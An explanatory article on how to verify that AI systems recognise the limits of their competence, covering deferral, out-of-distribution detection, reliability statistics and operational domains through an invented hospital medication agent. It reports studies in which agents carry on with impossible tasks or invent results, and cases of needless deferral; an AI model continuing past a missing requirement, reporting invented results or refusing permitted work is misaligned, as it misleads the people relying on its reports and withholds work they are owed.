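# Verifying that an AI system knows the limits of its competence and can adapt to unfamiliar situations

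## What has to be verified

People who deploy an AI system cannot test it on everything it will meet. They may still have good reason to rely on it if it copes with new kinds of situation, and recognises the cases it cannot handle and stops or asks for help. Verification here means producing evidence that a particular system does both well enough for a particular use. Military engineers met this problem early. Tate (2019) argued in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems* that the normal sequence of tests cannot cover every decision an autonomous system might face, so its users need some other assurance for situations unlike any that testers tried.

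The competence boundary is the line between the cases a system handles well enough for its purpose and those it does not. The boundary depends partly on who is judging. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doughnut truck that must reach its destination without meeting a motorcycle gang. Whether the truck's software counts as competent depends on how much delay and how many damaged doughnuts the evaluator will accept, and on the roads, the sensors and the weather. Self-assessment is the system's own estimate of whether it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a given task. Deferral, which includes answering "I don't know", means declining to act or answer and passing the case to a person or a safe fallback.

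In this field, a system "knows" its limits if its estimates of its competence match its results and its actions follow from those estimates, both of which outsiders can check. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests language models by giving them an expert-level question and, in a separate dialogue, asking whether they can answer it correctly. A model earns credit when its prediction matches the outcome. None of this requires consciousness, and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) states that its measurements do not establish "subjective self-awareness". Whether a model reaches its estimate by inspecting its own internal states or by some simpler method is a separate question.

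Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, meaning a language model connected to software that lets it look things up and take actions, to check 2,000 medication orders a day. The agent may approve an order, reject it or pass it to a pharmacist. Approving and rejecting both count as taking the case on, because either can be wrong. Only passing the order to the pharmacist counts as deferral. Eventually the agent will encounter a drug that came onto the market last month, a ward that has started recording body weight in pounds instead of kilograms, and a patient whose record is missing.

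### Recognising a limit and overcoming it

Recognition is the ability to tell that a case lies beyond the competence boundary. Adaptation is the ability to move that boundary by recovering good performance after a change in situation, without being rebuilt by developers. In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) sketch a search robot that meets a stuck door in a damaged building. When asked whether it can break the door open, the robot replies that it does not think so. Its human partner tells it to look for a hole in the wall, and it gets in that way. The robot recognised its limit, but its partner suggested the alternative. If the robot had found the hole unprompted, it would also have adapted.

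On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo vehicle in Austin, Texas, recognized that it was uncertain but could not adapt on its own, so its next action depended on a remote assistant's answer. It had stopped for a school bus that was loading children, and sent the assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

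The agent in the invented hospital could also show the opposite combination, adapting well but failing to notice when it lacks the information it needs. It meets the new drug, finds the manufacturer's dosing table and checks the order correctly. An hour later, the same resourcefulness leads it to guess a patient's missing weight from the ward average and approve a dose based on that guess.

Experiments similarly show that more skilled models are not always better at recognising what they can't do. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that several AI agents had solved and removed the software tools that every successful run had used. Human checkers examined 283 of the resulting tasks and judged about 95% of them truly impossible. The researchers had told the models to stop whenever a required tool was missing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest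 success rate on the original tasks, 59.6%, but carried on with 54.6% of the impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved 51.1% of the original tasks and carried on with only 23.5% of the impossible ones. This comparison addresses only part of the question, because success on the original tasks measures competence, not adaptation. The results for the Llama 3.1 family are more relevant to adaptation. The largest model recognised impossible tasks less well than a smaller one because it was more inclined to keep trying alternative approaches, which is also what adaptation requires.

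### Four outcomes, two of them errors

Each case is either within the system's competence or beyond it, and the system either attempts it or defers. The combinations look like this for the invented hospital agent:

| | The agent attempts the case | The agent defers |
|---|---|---|
| **Able** | Useful work: it approves a routine repeat order correctly | Needless deferral: it sends the same routine order to the pharmacist |
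| **Unable** | Overreach: it approves a dose calculated from a misread weight | Warranted deferral: it passes on an order with no patient record |

"Able" here means likely enough to succeed to meet the hospital's standard. An able system will still fail sometimes, so one failure does not show that it should have deferred.

A system that defers needlessly wastes time and is less available. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's robotaxis treat a signal that is out as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But the cars also sometimes asked staff to confirm the choice, and the outage created a backlog of requests. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo does not say how many requests were unnecessary,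 but its remedy was an update to let the cars proceed "more decisively", which suggests that it thought many were.

Overreach makes a system less safe. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026. Nobody was hurt, but California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company recalled all 4,488 vehicles. A software update on 6 November was meant to reduce the problem, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes within days, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). For now, the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. This prevents the overreach but causes many needless deferrals, since most freeway trips involve no closed lane.

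A developer can make a system look cautious by having it refuse or refer more tasks, but this can make it less useful. If the hospital agent referred all 2,000 daily orders to a pharmacist, it would never approve a wrong dose, but it would be worthless. Even referring one order in ten would take up ten hours of pharmacists' time a day, at three minutes per order. In an experiment on simulated retail work, Chen and colleagues searched for a better harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions, and rewarded only correct refusals of impossible tasks. On new tasks, the winning harness correctly refused 8 of 32 impossible tasks, the same as the original, while its success on possible tasks fell from 19 of 32 to 9 of 32. These are single runs on small sets, but the drop is large, and a test that counted only refusals would have missed it.

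The table sorts cases by what the system does, because a system can also notice a problem without acting on it. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, agents worked at a computer's command line on tasks with a hidden or open obstacle, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks. The full standard also required it to stop, give the right reason and invent no result, and it met that standard in only 26 tasks. Some of the gap comes from the strictness of the standard, so the whole gap can't be attributed to agents knowingly continuing despite the obstacle.

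Both research groups used tasks that were impossible for anyone with the information and tools provided, which makes the tasks easy to label. The hospital's missing record is the same kind of case, because a pharmacist couldn't proceed either until someone found it. But a rare chemotherapy order for a child might be beyond the agent and routine for a specialist. An agent that reliably spots missing records may not recognize that the chemotherapy order is too hard for it.

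### Unfamiliar is not the same as too hard

Whether a system can handle an input is a different question from whether it has seen anything like it, though the second question looks easier to answer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and shows that this set only partly overlaps with the set of inputs that resemble its training data.

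Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier and a standard collection of small photographs. The classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary test images. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% when the images are brightened by a factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. No point on that scale marks where unfamiliarity begins. A monitor that rejected every image brightened by a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught, and one that trusted every ordinary image would let through the 6.3% that the classifier gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues worry more about the errors on ordinary images, because nothing unusual in the input signals them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) finds that many detectors make the reverse mistake of treating a model's high uncertainty as a sign that the input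 is unfamiliar, when it may be familiar but hard to classify.

The competence boundary also differs from the edge of the operational domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside, but the detector may never have learned the rare sign because so few training images included it. The detector may also miss a sign with plenty of training images, because the settings that gave the best overall score happened to work poorly for that sign.

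In the invented hospital, the new drug may be harmless even though it looks alarming. If it belongs to a well-known family and its dosing rules are available, the agent can check it as it checks the others. The change of units is more dangerous. A child who weighs 20 kilograms now appears in the record as 44, which is a believable weight for an older child, and an agent that reads the figure as kilograms will accept 2.2 times the proper dose. Because every field is filled in and every number is plausible, only a check of weight against age, or a notice about the new convention, would reveal the change. Hodge and colleagues list a similar mismatch, between Celsius and Fahrenheit, among the causes of distribution shift, which is a difference between the mix of cases on which a system was trained or tested and the mix it now meets.

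### Before, during and after the task

A system can assess itself before, during and after a task, and each assessment informs different decisions. Frasca and colleagues take this division from a US Office of Naval Research programme announcement. They extended existing robot-control software to do some of each, and demonstrated it on a Nao, a small commercial robot. Before the robot performs a dance, it looks up its stored chance of success, 0.9. If it has no record of an action, it multiplies the chances of success of the steps, so seven steps at 0.95 each would give about 0.70. A basic movement it has never tried gets a placeholder of 0.5, which isn't based on evidence. During the dance, it checks whether the conditions it relies on, such as standing upright, still hold. Afterwards, it updates the stored chance of success.

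An estimate made beforehand lets a person decide whether to hand over the task. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) found that such estimates reduced the number of failed tasks when people worked with a robot. However, the tasks were short and simple. According to the paper, an early estimate can quickly become outdated on longer tasks, and the person may then push the robot past its limits without realising it.

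Agents seem to find it hardest to respect limits that they discover only partway through a task. Chen and colleagues included traps, tasks that look sound until the agent opens a file or queries a database. Their best all-round harnesses handled 44% of the traps at the command line and 24% in retail, compared with roughly two-thirds or more of the obstacles visible from the start. On fresh retail traps, every version scored zero out of eleven. The hospital agent's missing record is such a trap if the order looks complete and the lookup fails only later. Assessment afterwards is still useful in that case, because a doubt raised ten minutes after an approval can stop a dose that the nurse has not yet given.

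### Where the question came from

The question developed around military and aerospace machines. In 2016 Tate, Grier and colleagues told the US Department of Defense, in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, that comprehensive testing was impractical for systems whose response to the same input can change over time. They proposed that a certifying body instead license such systems for defined conditions as evidence accumulated, much as a car licence does not cover motorcycles. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, followed in 2019 with a programme on machine learning that can report its own competence, which Nextgov described in *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb*. Israelsen and colleagues, several of whom work in aerospace engineering, start from the safety margins that engineers leave in any design with uncertain loads, and ask that software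 estimate its margin for each task.

Machine learning researchers first approached this problem through classifiers that can decline to answer. Chen and colleagues trace this research from a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener, through work in 2022 on whether language models can predict which of their answers are right, to tests in 2025 and 2026 of whether models and agents abstain when they should. They borrow from older psychology the distinction between monitoring one's knowledge and controlling one's behaviour.

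General-purpose agents make all of this harder because nobody can list all their tasks. Cars already operate in what Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call an open context, an environment that changes over time and is too varied for anyone to specify the right behaviour in every condition. But a car's job is always to drive, whereas a general-purpose agent takes whatever job its user types in and may find its own way of doing it. Cheng and colleagues could call their tasks impossible only because each agent had a fixed set of tools. If the hospital agent also had a web browser and permission to write its own programs, a tester who took away its dosing database could no longer say in advance whether it should refuse the next order.

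## Working out how much testing alone can prove

There are far too many possible orders for a hospital to test its agent on every one, so it can't find the exact competence boundary that way. This is true even if we consider only yes-or-no questions about an order, such as whether the patient is a child, is pregnant, has poor kidney function or already takes a blood thinner. Each further question doubles the number of combinations, so 20 questions give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. At 2,000 orders a day, the invented hospital would need more than 17 months of normal work to see each combination once. With 30 questions, it would need about 1,470 years.

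Real orders vary much more than this. Weights and laboratory results are numbers, and doctors add notes in ordinary language. A 20-word note drawn from a vocabulary of only 1,000 words could take 10⁶⁰ forms. Nearly all of them would be nonsense, but there would still be far too many sensible ones to test. The number of possible images from a car's cameras is practically unlimited too. An agent's decision may also depend on what it read earlier in the day, so a tester would have to repeat the same order after many different histories.

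Software can succeed on one case and fail on a similar one, so testers can't assume that the cases they skip would pass. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites an analysis of large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A large program can contain many such faults, and a test of any realistic length would miss almost all of them.

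### What a run without failures supports

Sampling cannot show that a system never fails, but it can put a limit on how often it fails. Suppose the hospital draws orders at random from its ordinary work and checks the agent's decision on each. Let p be the unknown chance that the agent decides a random order wrongly. If the orders are independent of one another, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

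(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n cases without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …*, give the same derivation and show that the 3 becomes 9.2 at 99.99% confidence.

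For the hospital, 3,000 orders without an error support the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. At 2,000 orders a day, that still allows up to two wrong orders a day, or 730 a year. To claim no more than one a year, the hospital would need 2.19 million correct decisions, which is three years of work without a mistake. For any system, claiming at most one failure in a given period requires a record without failures about three times as long as that period.

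The sample should contain only orders that the agent decided itself, because counting deferrals as correct would reward needless ones.

"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would pass this test at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. A vendor who submitted 20 agents, each wrong on 1 order in 1,000, could expect one of them to pass by luck. Good agents will also often fail the test. One that errs on average once in 3,000 orders has a third of the failure rate in the claim, but only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 orders without a mistake. Even an agent that errs once in 10,000 would fail about a quarter of the time.

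### When the sample contains failures

A wrong order in the sample does not end the exercise, but it does make it longer. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, give the general formula. For k failures, the tester adds up the chances of seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k failures at the failure rate in question, and finds the sample size at which the total drops to 5%. For the hospital's claim of "below 1 in 1,000", the formula gives these approximate sizes:

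| Wrong orders in the sample | Orders needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

If the agent makes one mistake, the test needs about 1,750 more orders, and the agent must get all of them right. The tester also has to choose a row before starting. If the tester instead extends the test after each mistake to meet the next row, a bad agent gets several chances to pass, and the risk of accepting it rises above 5%.

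Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, criticises the usual shortcut formulas for test mileage because they rely on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation when crashes are few. A table in Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, shows how large the error can be. To support a claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death during testing, the shortcut gives a requirement of 243 million miles, while the formula in the table above gives 1.15 billion. Even with no deaths, the test would have to cover 727 million miles.

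### Claims that are too strong to test

Engineers of aircraft controls reached the limits of this method decades ago. They needed the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight to be about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software against that requirement. Software that just meets it fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would take over a million years on average to fail, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years to produce one failure. One failure is also too little evidence to establish the failure rate. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take those 10,000 copies about 340 years without a failure.

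In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini treated the problem as one of prediction in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches a system run for t hours without a failure, averaging over all the failure rates that could explain the run gives a chance of t/(t + s) that the system will survive another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has a one in two chance of surviving another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of surviving another 9,000. In 2000, Littlewood called the claims that failure-free running can support "fairly modest" for any feasible period of observation.

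Driverless cars face a weaker requirement because they are compared with human drivers, who are much less reliable than aircraft controls. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that they do no worse, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars' safety by driving them before release.

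Ten years later, Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026. They could accumulate those miles because they went into service before they had driven that far. The total is close to RAND's figure, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car stays the same throughout. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so their record provides little evidence of how safely they would drive on other roads.

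More common failures are much easier to measure. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for an American insurers' institute, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, and found that the cars' rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. Most organisations that deploy an AI system have this easier task. The hospital can test for one wrong order in 1,000 within days, and testing for one a year is at least conceivable. The necessary test would take longer than the system stays in use only when a single failure would be a catastrophe.

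### How far parallel copies help

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that make decisions rarely and can be tested quickly. The length of a test depends on how many decisions the system makes in service and how quickly a tester can run each one. Flight software makes ten or more decisions a second, so testing cannot go much faster than flying. If a system instead receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the test for the same 10⁻⁹ requirement shrinks from over a million years to 1.3 years. With one input a month, it takes 16 days.

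Software agents seem ideal for parallel testing because a company can start a thousand copies in an afternoon. If the hospital agent takes 30 seconds per order, a thousand copies can process a full day's orders every minute. They would process the 2.19 million orders needed to support the claim of one mistake a year in about 18 hours.

But somebody must then judge whether each decision was right. Butler and Finelli gave this as a reason why testing often takes longer than real use. Checking 2.19 million orders at three minutes each would occupy about 60 pharmacists for a year. The problem is worse where every case needs detailed labels. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated the cost of labeling enough camera images to show directly that a car's vision software is safe enough. Their lowest figure was 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. The estimate depends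 on several rough assumptions, including that the public would want the cars to be ten times safer than human drivers. But even if safety were measured by injuries, which are about a hundred times as common as deaths, the labeling would still cost more than ten billion euros.

The hospital could save labour by comparing the agent's decisions with those its pharmacists made at the time, but this would measure agreement with the pharmacists, even where they were wrong. It could also use another model to mark the agent's decisions, but it would have to test that model too.

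The supply of orders is limited as well. Running a thousand copies of the agent on the same 2,000 orders shows how consistent it is on those orders, but not how it would handle others. To find 2.19 million different orders, the hospital would have to go back three years, when some of its drugs and rules were different. Old records also don't show how a doctor would have answered a question from the agent. None of this is much of an obstacle to the weaker claim of 1 in 1,000, which requires 3,000 orders. The copies would need a minute and a half for those, and the pharmacists would need 150 hours.

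### Four assumptions behind the bound

The 3/n rule assumes that each kind of case makes up the same share of the test as it does of real use. Littlewood stresses that a reliability figure applies to a system in a particular environment, and that testers can't use results from one environment to calculate reliability in another. They therefore need a model of how often each condition occurs in use.

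Even a perfectly representative sample can miss a serious failure in a small group of cases. If one order in 2,000 is for a child's chemotherapy and the agent gets every one of them wrong, these errors produce an overall failure rate of 1 in 2,000, which is well within the claim of "below 1 in 1,000". A sample of 3,000 orders would contain an average of 1.5 such orders, and there is a 22% chance that it would contain none. To support the same claim about children's chemotherapy alone, the hospital would need 3,000 of those orders, which would take about eight years to collect at one a day. A drug that came onto the market last month does not appear in the old orders. The rule is therefore least useful for unfamiliar situations, unless testers can sample from whole classes of new situations instead of waiting for individual cases to occur.

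Independence is harder to check than representativeness. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a car to make a string of mistakes. The agent's errors will cluster in the same way when the invented ward starts recording weights in pounds. If the hospital took all 3,000 test orders from one quiet week, it has only one week's worth of evidence about such changes.

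Salako and Zhao add a second number to the usual model, the chance that one failure follows another, and allow the assessor to be uncertain about it. In one of their examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. As the failure-free run grows, the assessor's confidence in the 1 in 10,000 limit rises for a while and then falls. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 should have failed about ten times in a million uses. If it has not failed once, the assessor has to consider other explanations, such as test cases that are too easy or a marker that misses failures. In some circumstances, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. The result depends on taking the least favourable view that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, so it is more a warning about very long perfect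 records than a forecast. A hospital that sees no errors in a large test should still check its marking before relying on the result.

Independence matters again if the hospital adds a second agent to check the first. If each agent misses 1 error in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 1 error in a million, and a few thousand tests of each would be enough to support that figure. Gottschalk and colleagues tried this approach with image classifiers on small academic datasets. Even networks with different designs and training data tended to fail on the same images, with a correlation close to 0.6.

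The tester also needs a reliable way to judge the answers. If the pharmacists who mark the test overlook half of the agent's mistakes, then 3,000 apparently correct orders support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 in 500, or up to four wrong orders a day. Pharmacists are most likely to miss a mistake when they rely on the same faulty information as the agent. A pharmacist who reads 44 in the weight field and assumes kilograms will approve the same overdose.

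Finally, the deployed system must be the one that passed the test. Littlewood recommends that assessors of critical systems treat a program as new after every fix and count only the failure-free running since then, because a fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes. If the hospital's supplier updates the model every month, the agent never handles more than about 60,000 orders in one version. A month without errors supports an error rate of 1 in 20,000, or one wrong order every ten days, and the count returns to zero with the next update. An agent that learns from notes it keeps on past orders changes all the time, so the adaptation people want from it undermines the statistics they would use to check it.

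Developers sometimes try to reuse evidence from earlier versions by projecting the trend in reliability from one version to the next. Littlewood describes a military control system whose expected time to the next failure grew from 289 to 1,054 seconds as engineers removed faults. That less than fourfold improvement took nearly twelve times as much total testing. Zhao and colleagues fitted such trends to 51 months of records of Waymo's test drivers taking over from the car. They found the trends useful for planning tests but unsuitable for safety decisions, because a trend cannot show the effect of the latest change.

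No real test meets all four assumptions, but the arithmetic is still useful for identifying claims that are too optimistic. One of the researchers who revisited RAND's calculation defended it on these grounds in December 2025, in a mailing-list discussion called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. A claim is too optimistic if it needs more evidence than its makers have even when every assumption holds. The 3/n rule works well for this check. For example, a supplier who reports 500 test cases without an error and promises at most one error in 10,000 has promised more than those tests can support.

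### Simulation, proof and earlier evidence

Simulation can supply many more cases than road testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that Waymo had by then driven about 20 million miles on roads and 10 billion in simulation, more than the 8.8 billion that RAND had asked for. They accept simulated results as evidence only to the extent that people can trust the simulator. The simulator would have to produce each hazard about as often as it occurs in reality, and the car or agent would have to react to a simulated hazard as it would to a real one.

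Testers can check a simulator against real data for common events, but not for events that have hardly ever happened. Butler and Finelli made a similar point about mathematical models of reliability, that experiments can show a model is wrong but can never show it is right about failures too rare to observe. A simulator of the hospital's orders would generate weights in pounds only if one of its designers had thought of it. Simulation is much better at finding failures than at proving their absence. If the agent approves an overdose in a realistic simulated record, that single case shows the hospital that the agent can miss one.

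Formal proof avoids sampling. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do, and proves mathematically that the software meets it for every possible input. The hospital could surround its agent with a small conventional program that blocks any dose above a fixed number of milligrams per kilogram, and prove that no such dose ever gets through. The proof would cover every combination of conditions. In 2019 Zhao and colleagues judged that nobody could yet prove the design of a car's learned components correct, and looked instead to simple safety systems of this kind, such as one that brings the car to a stop.

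Better methods of proof would help with the learned components, but not with a specification that omits something. When the ward changes to pounds, the blocking program still compares the dose with the number in the weight field, exactly as its engineers proved it would, and the child still receives the overdose. In an open context such as a road or a hospital, the most important unfamiliar cases are likely to be missing from the specification as well.

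Both kinds of evidence can still reduce the amount of testing needed if there is a sound way to combine them with test results, and Bayesian statistics provides one. The assessor begins with a prior, which states how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and revises it as results come in. But when a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target", and the method uses the least favourable prior that fits it.

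Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's question. Before any road test, their assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the chance that the car is only just worse than a human driver, because that kind of unsafe car is the hardest to detect. The odds in favour of the safe car start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to roughly double them. In 69 million miles, the safe car has a 99% chance of causing no deaths and the other car has a 47% chance. A record with no deaths is therefore about 2.1 times as likely with the safe car, which raises the odds to about 19 to 1. The assessor needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million.

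By the same arithmetic, if the hospital is already 90% confident that its agent errs no more than once in 100,000 orders, it needs only about 755 correct orders to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it starts out 10% confident, it needs about 5,200.

The saving therefore comes from the 90%, which somebody has to justify. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper suggests starting with how many of the similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as good as their developers believed. Their 2019 paper describes justifying prior beliefs strong enough for the safety that people want from driverless cars as an unsolved problem. The method also requires far more testing after a failure. If one death occurs, supporting the claim of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes 3.88 billion miles, more than three times as many as under the standard formula. Even a perfect record,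 however long, cannot support a claim stronger than the target the assessor set at the start.

The hospital's obvious source of prior confidence is other hospitals' experience with the same agent. If the agent has done well there, the hospital has reason to expect good decisions on routine orders. It has much less reason to trust the agent with a drug introduced last month, which those hospitals have barely used, or with a ward that records weight in a unit none of them uses.

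## Stating where the system is supposed to be competent

A tester can check a competence boundary only against a claim about where it should lie. "The agent checks medication orders accurately" is too vague, because its supplier could excuse any failure as an unusual case. A usable claim gives the task, the conditions under which the system should perform it, the success rate it must reach, the cost of each kind of error, and what should happen when the conditions do not hold. For the invented hospital agent, it might read:

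| Part of the claim | Hospital agent |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare each order with the patient's record and the dosing database, then approve it, reject it or pass it to a pharmacist |
| Conditions | Adults on general wards; a drug with an entry in the dosing database; a weight in kilograms from the past week; a kidney test from the past two days; the same version of the agent that the hospital tested; no chemotherapy |
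| Required success rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's own decisions wrong, with 95% confidence, and the same for patients with poor kidney function counted separately; no more than 1 in 20 orders that meet the conditions passed to a pharmacist |
| Cost of errors | A wrong approval counts as 1,000 pharmacist checks, a wrong rejection as 20 and a needless deferral as one |
| Outside the conditions | Hold the order, pass it to a pharmacist and name the condition that failed; if the record does not settle whether a condition holds, treat it as failed |

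The limit on deferrals stops the supplier from meeting the error rate by having the agent pass nearly every order to a pharmacist. When the agent should defer depends on how bad a wrong approval is compared with an extra pharmacist check. If a wrong approval is as bad as 1,000 checks, approving an order with a chance p of being wrong has an expected harm equal to 1,000p checks, while deferring takes one check. The agent should therefore approve the order only if p is below 1 in 1,000. If the hospital decided that a wrong approval was ten times as bad, the threshold would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the agent would have to defer more often. The hospital has to choose this weighting because no test can determine it.

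Some requirements are too broad to check against a single decision. Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026), in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*, divide each one into criteria that a marker can judge as "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined". Their example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak and must not increase transmission. Its three criteria are that it asks about vaccination status if it is unknown, declines questions about other diseases, and explains how measles spreads whenever it discusses public transport. Experts then weight each criterion by the consequences of failing it. But a reply could meet all three and still tell an infected person to take the bus, so a subject expert has to check the criteria as well as the answers. For the hospital, one criterion would be that the agent defers when a patient's weight is missing instead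 of estimating it.

Utah is testing an AI agent from the company Doctronic that renews prescriptions within a stated domain. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* limits it to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed. About 190 drugs qualify, and Fortune (2026) reports that the list excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injections. The chair of the medical board still objected, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that it includes blood thinners. Doctors must review every renewal at first, but accounts differ on how long this lasts. Fortune reports the first 250 renewals in each drug category, while *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports the first 250 patients.

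Doctronic says its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in the pilot's first five months. The sample was small, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. Neither shows whether the system is good enough unless someone has first set the rate it must reach.

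### Listing conditions and how often they occur

The hospital can map the agent's competence without relying on the agent's own estimates. One way is to start with the operational domain, which engineers of automated vehicles describe with a list of conditions. The ISO definition quoted in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that looks for faulty welds in photographs. Experts specified the acceptable brightness, a rotation of no more than 30 degrees either way and a shift of no more than 5 millimetres. Software can measure all of these from the photograph. The hospital's conditions are harder to check, because the number 44 in a weight field could mean kilograms or pounds.

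A list of conditions is not enough to define a success rate, as Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows with an invented image classifier. It correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and its developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester chooses 900 cats and 100 dogs, and measures 94%. Another chooses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the true figure is:

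(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) = 90.7%

Both testers marked every picture honestly, but the second would reject a classifier that performs as promised. Either could have found the true figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their actual shares.

Wiesbrock's remedy is to attach frequencies to the list of conditions. In his main example, a railway, the modeller gives the frequency of each property separately, such as 10% for urban lines and 40% for freight lines, because nobody could write down a frequency for every combination. Simple rules describe how the properties depend on one another, such as that high-speed lines tend to have longer and straighter sections. An algorithm then calculates a probability for every combination.

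To produce a test case, the software draws a combination at random according to these probabilities, such as a track of five sections that begins with a short left curve. It then picks an exact length from the range that "short" stands for, and a simulator can turn the result into a scene. The hospital could do the same with ward, age, drug family and kidney function, including a rule that older patients more often have poor kidneys. Its staff would then find or write an order to match each combination.

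Wiesbrock says the modeller should keep dividing the domain into classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically in practice, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

The same model supports a stopping rule, because testers can treat randomly drawn cases as a statistical sample. They set the highest error rate they will allow, p₀, and a lower rate that they expect of a good system, p. They also choose the risk they will accept of failing a good system and of passing a bad one. If both risks are 5%, the number of cases needed is:

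n = [1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀))) ÷ (p₀ − p)]²

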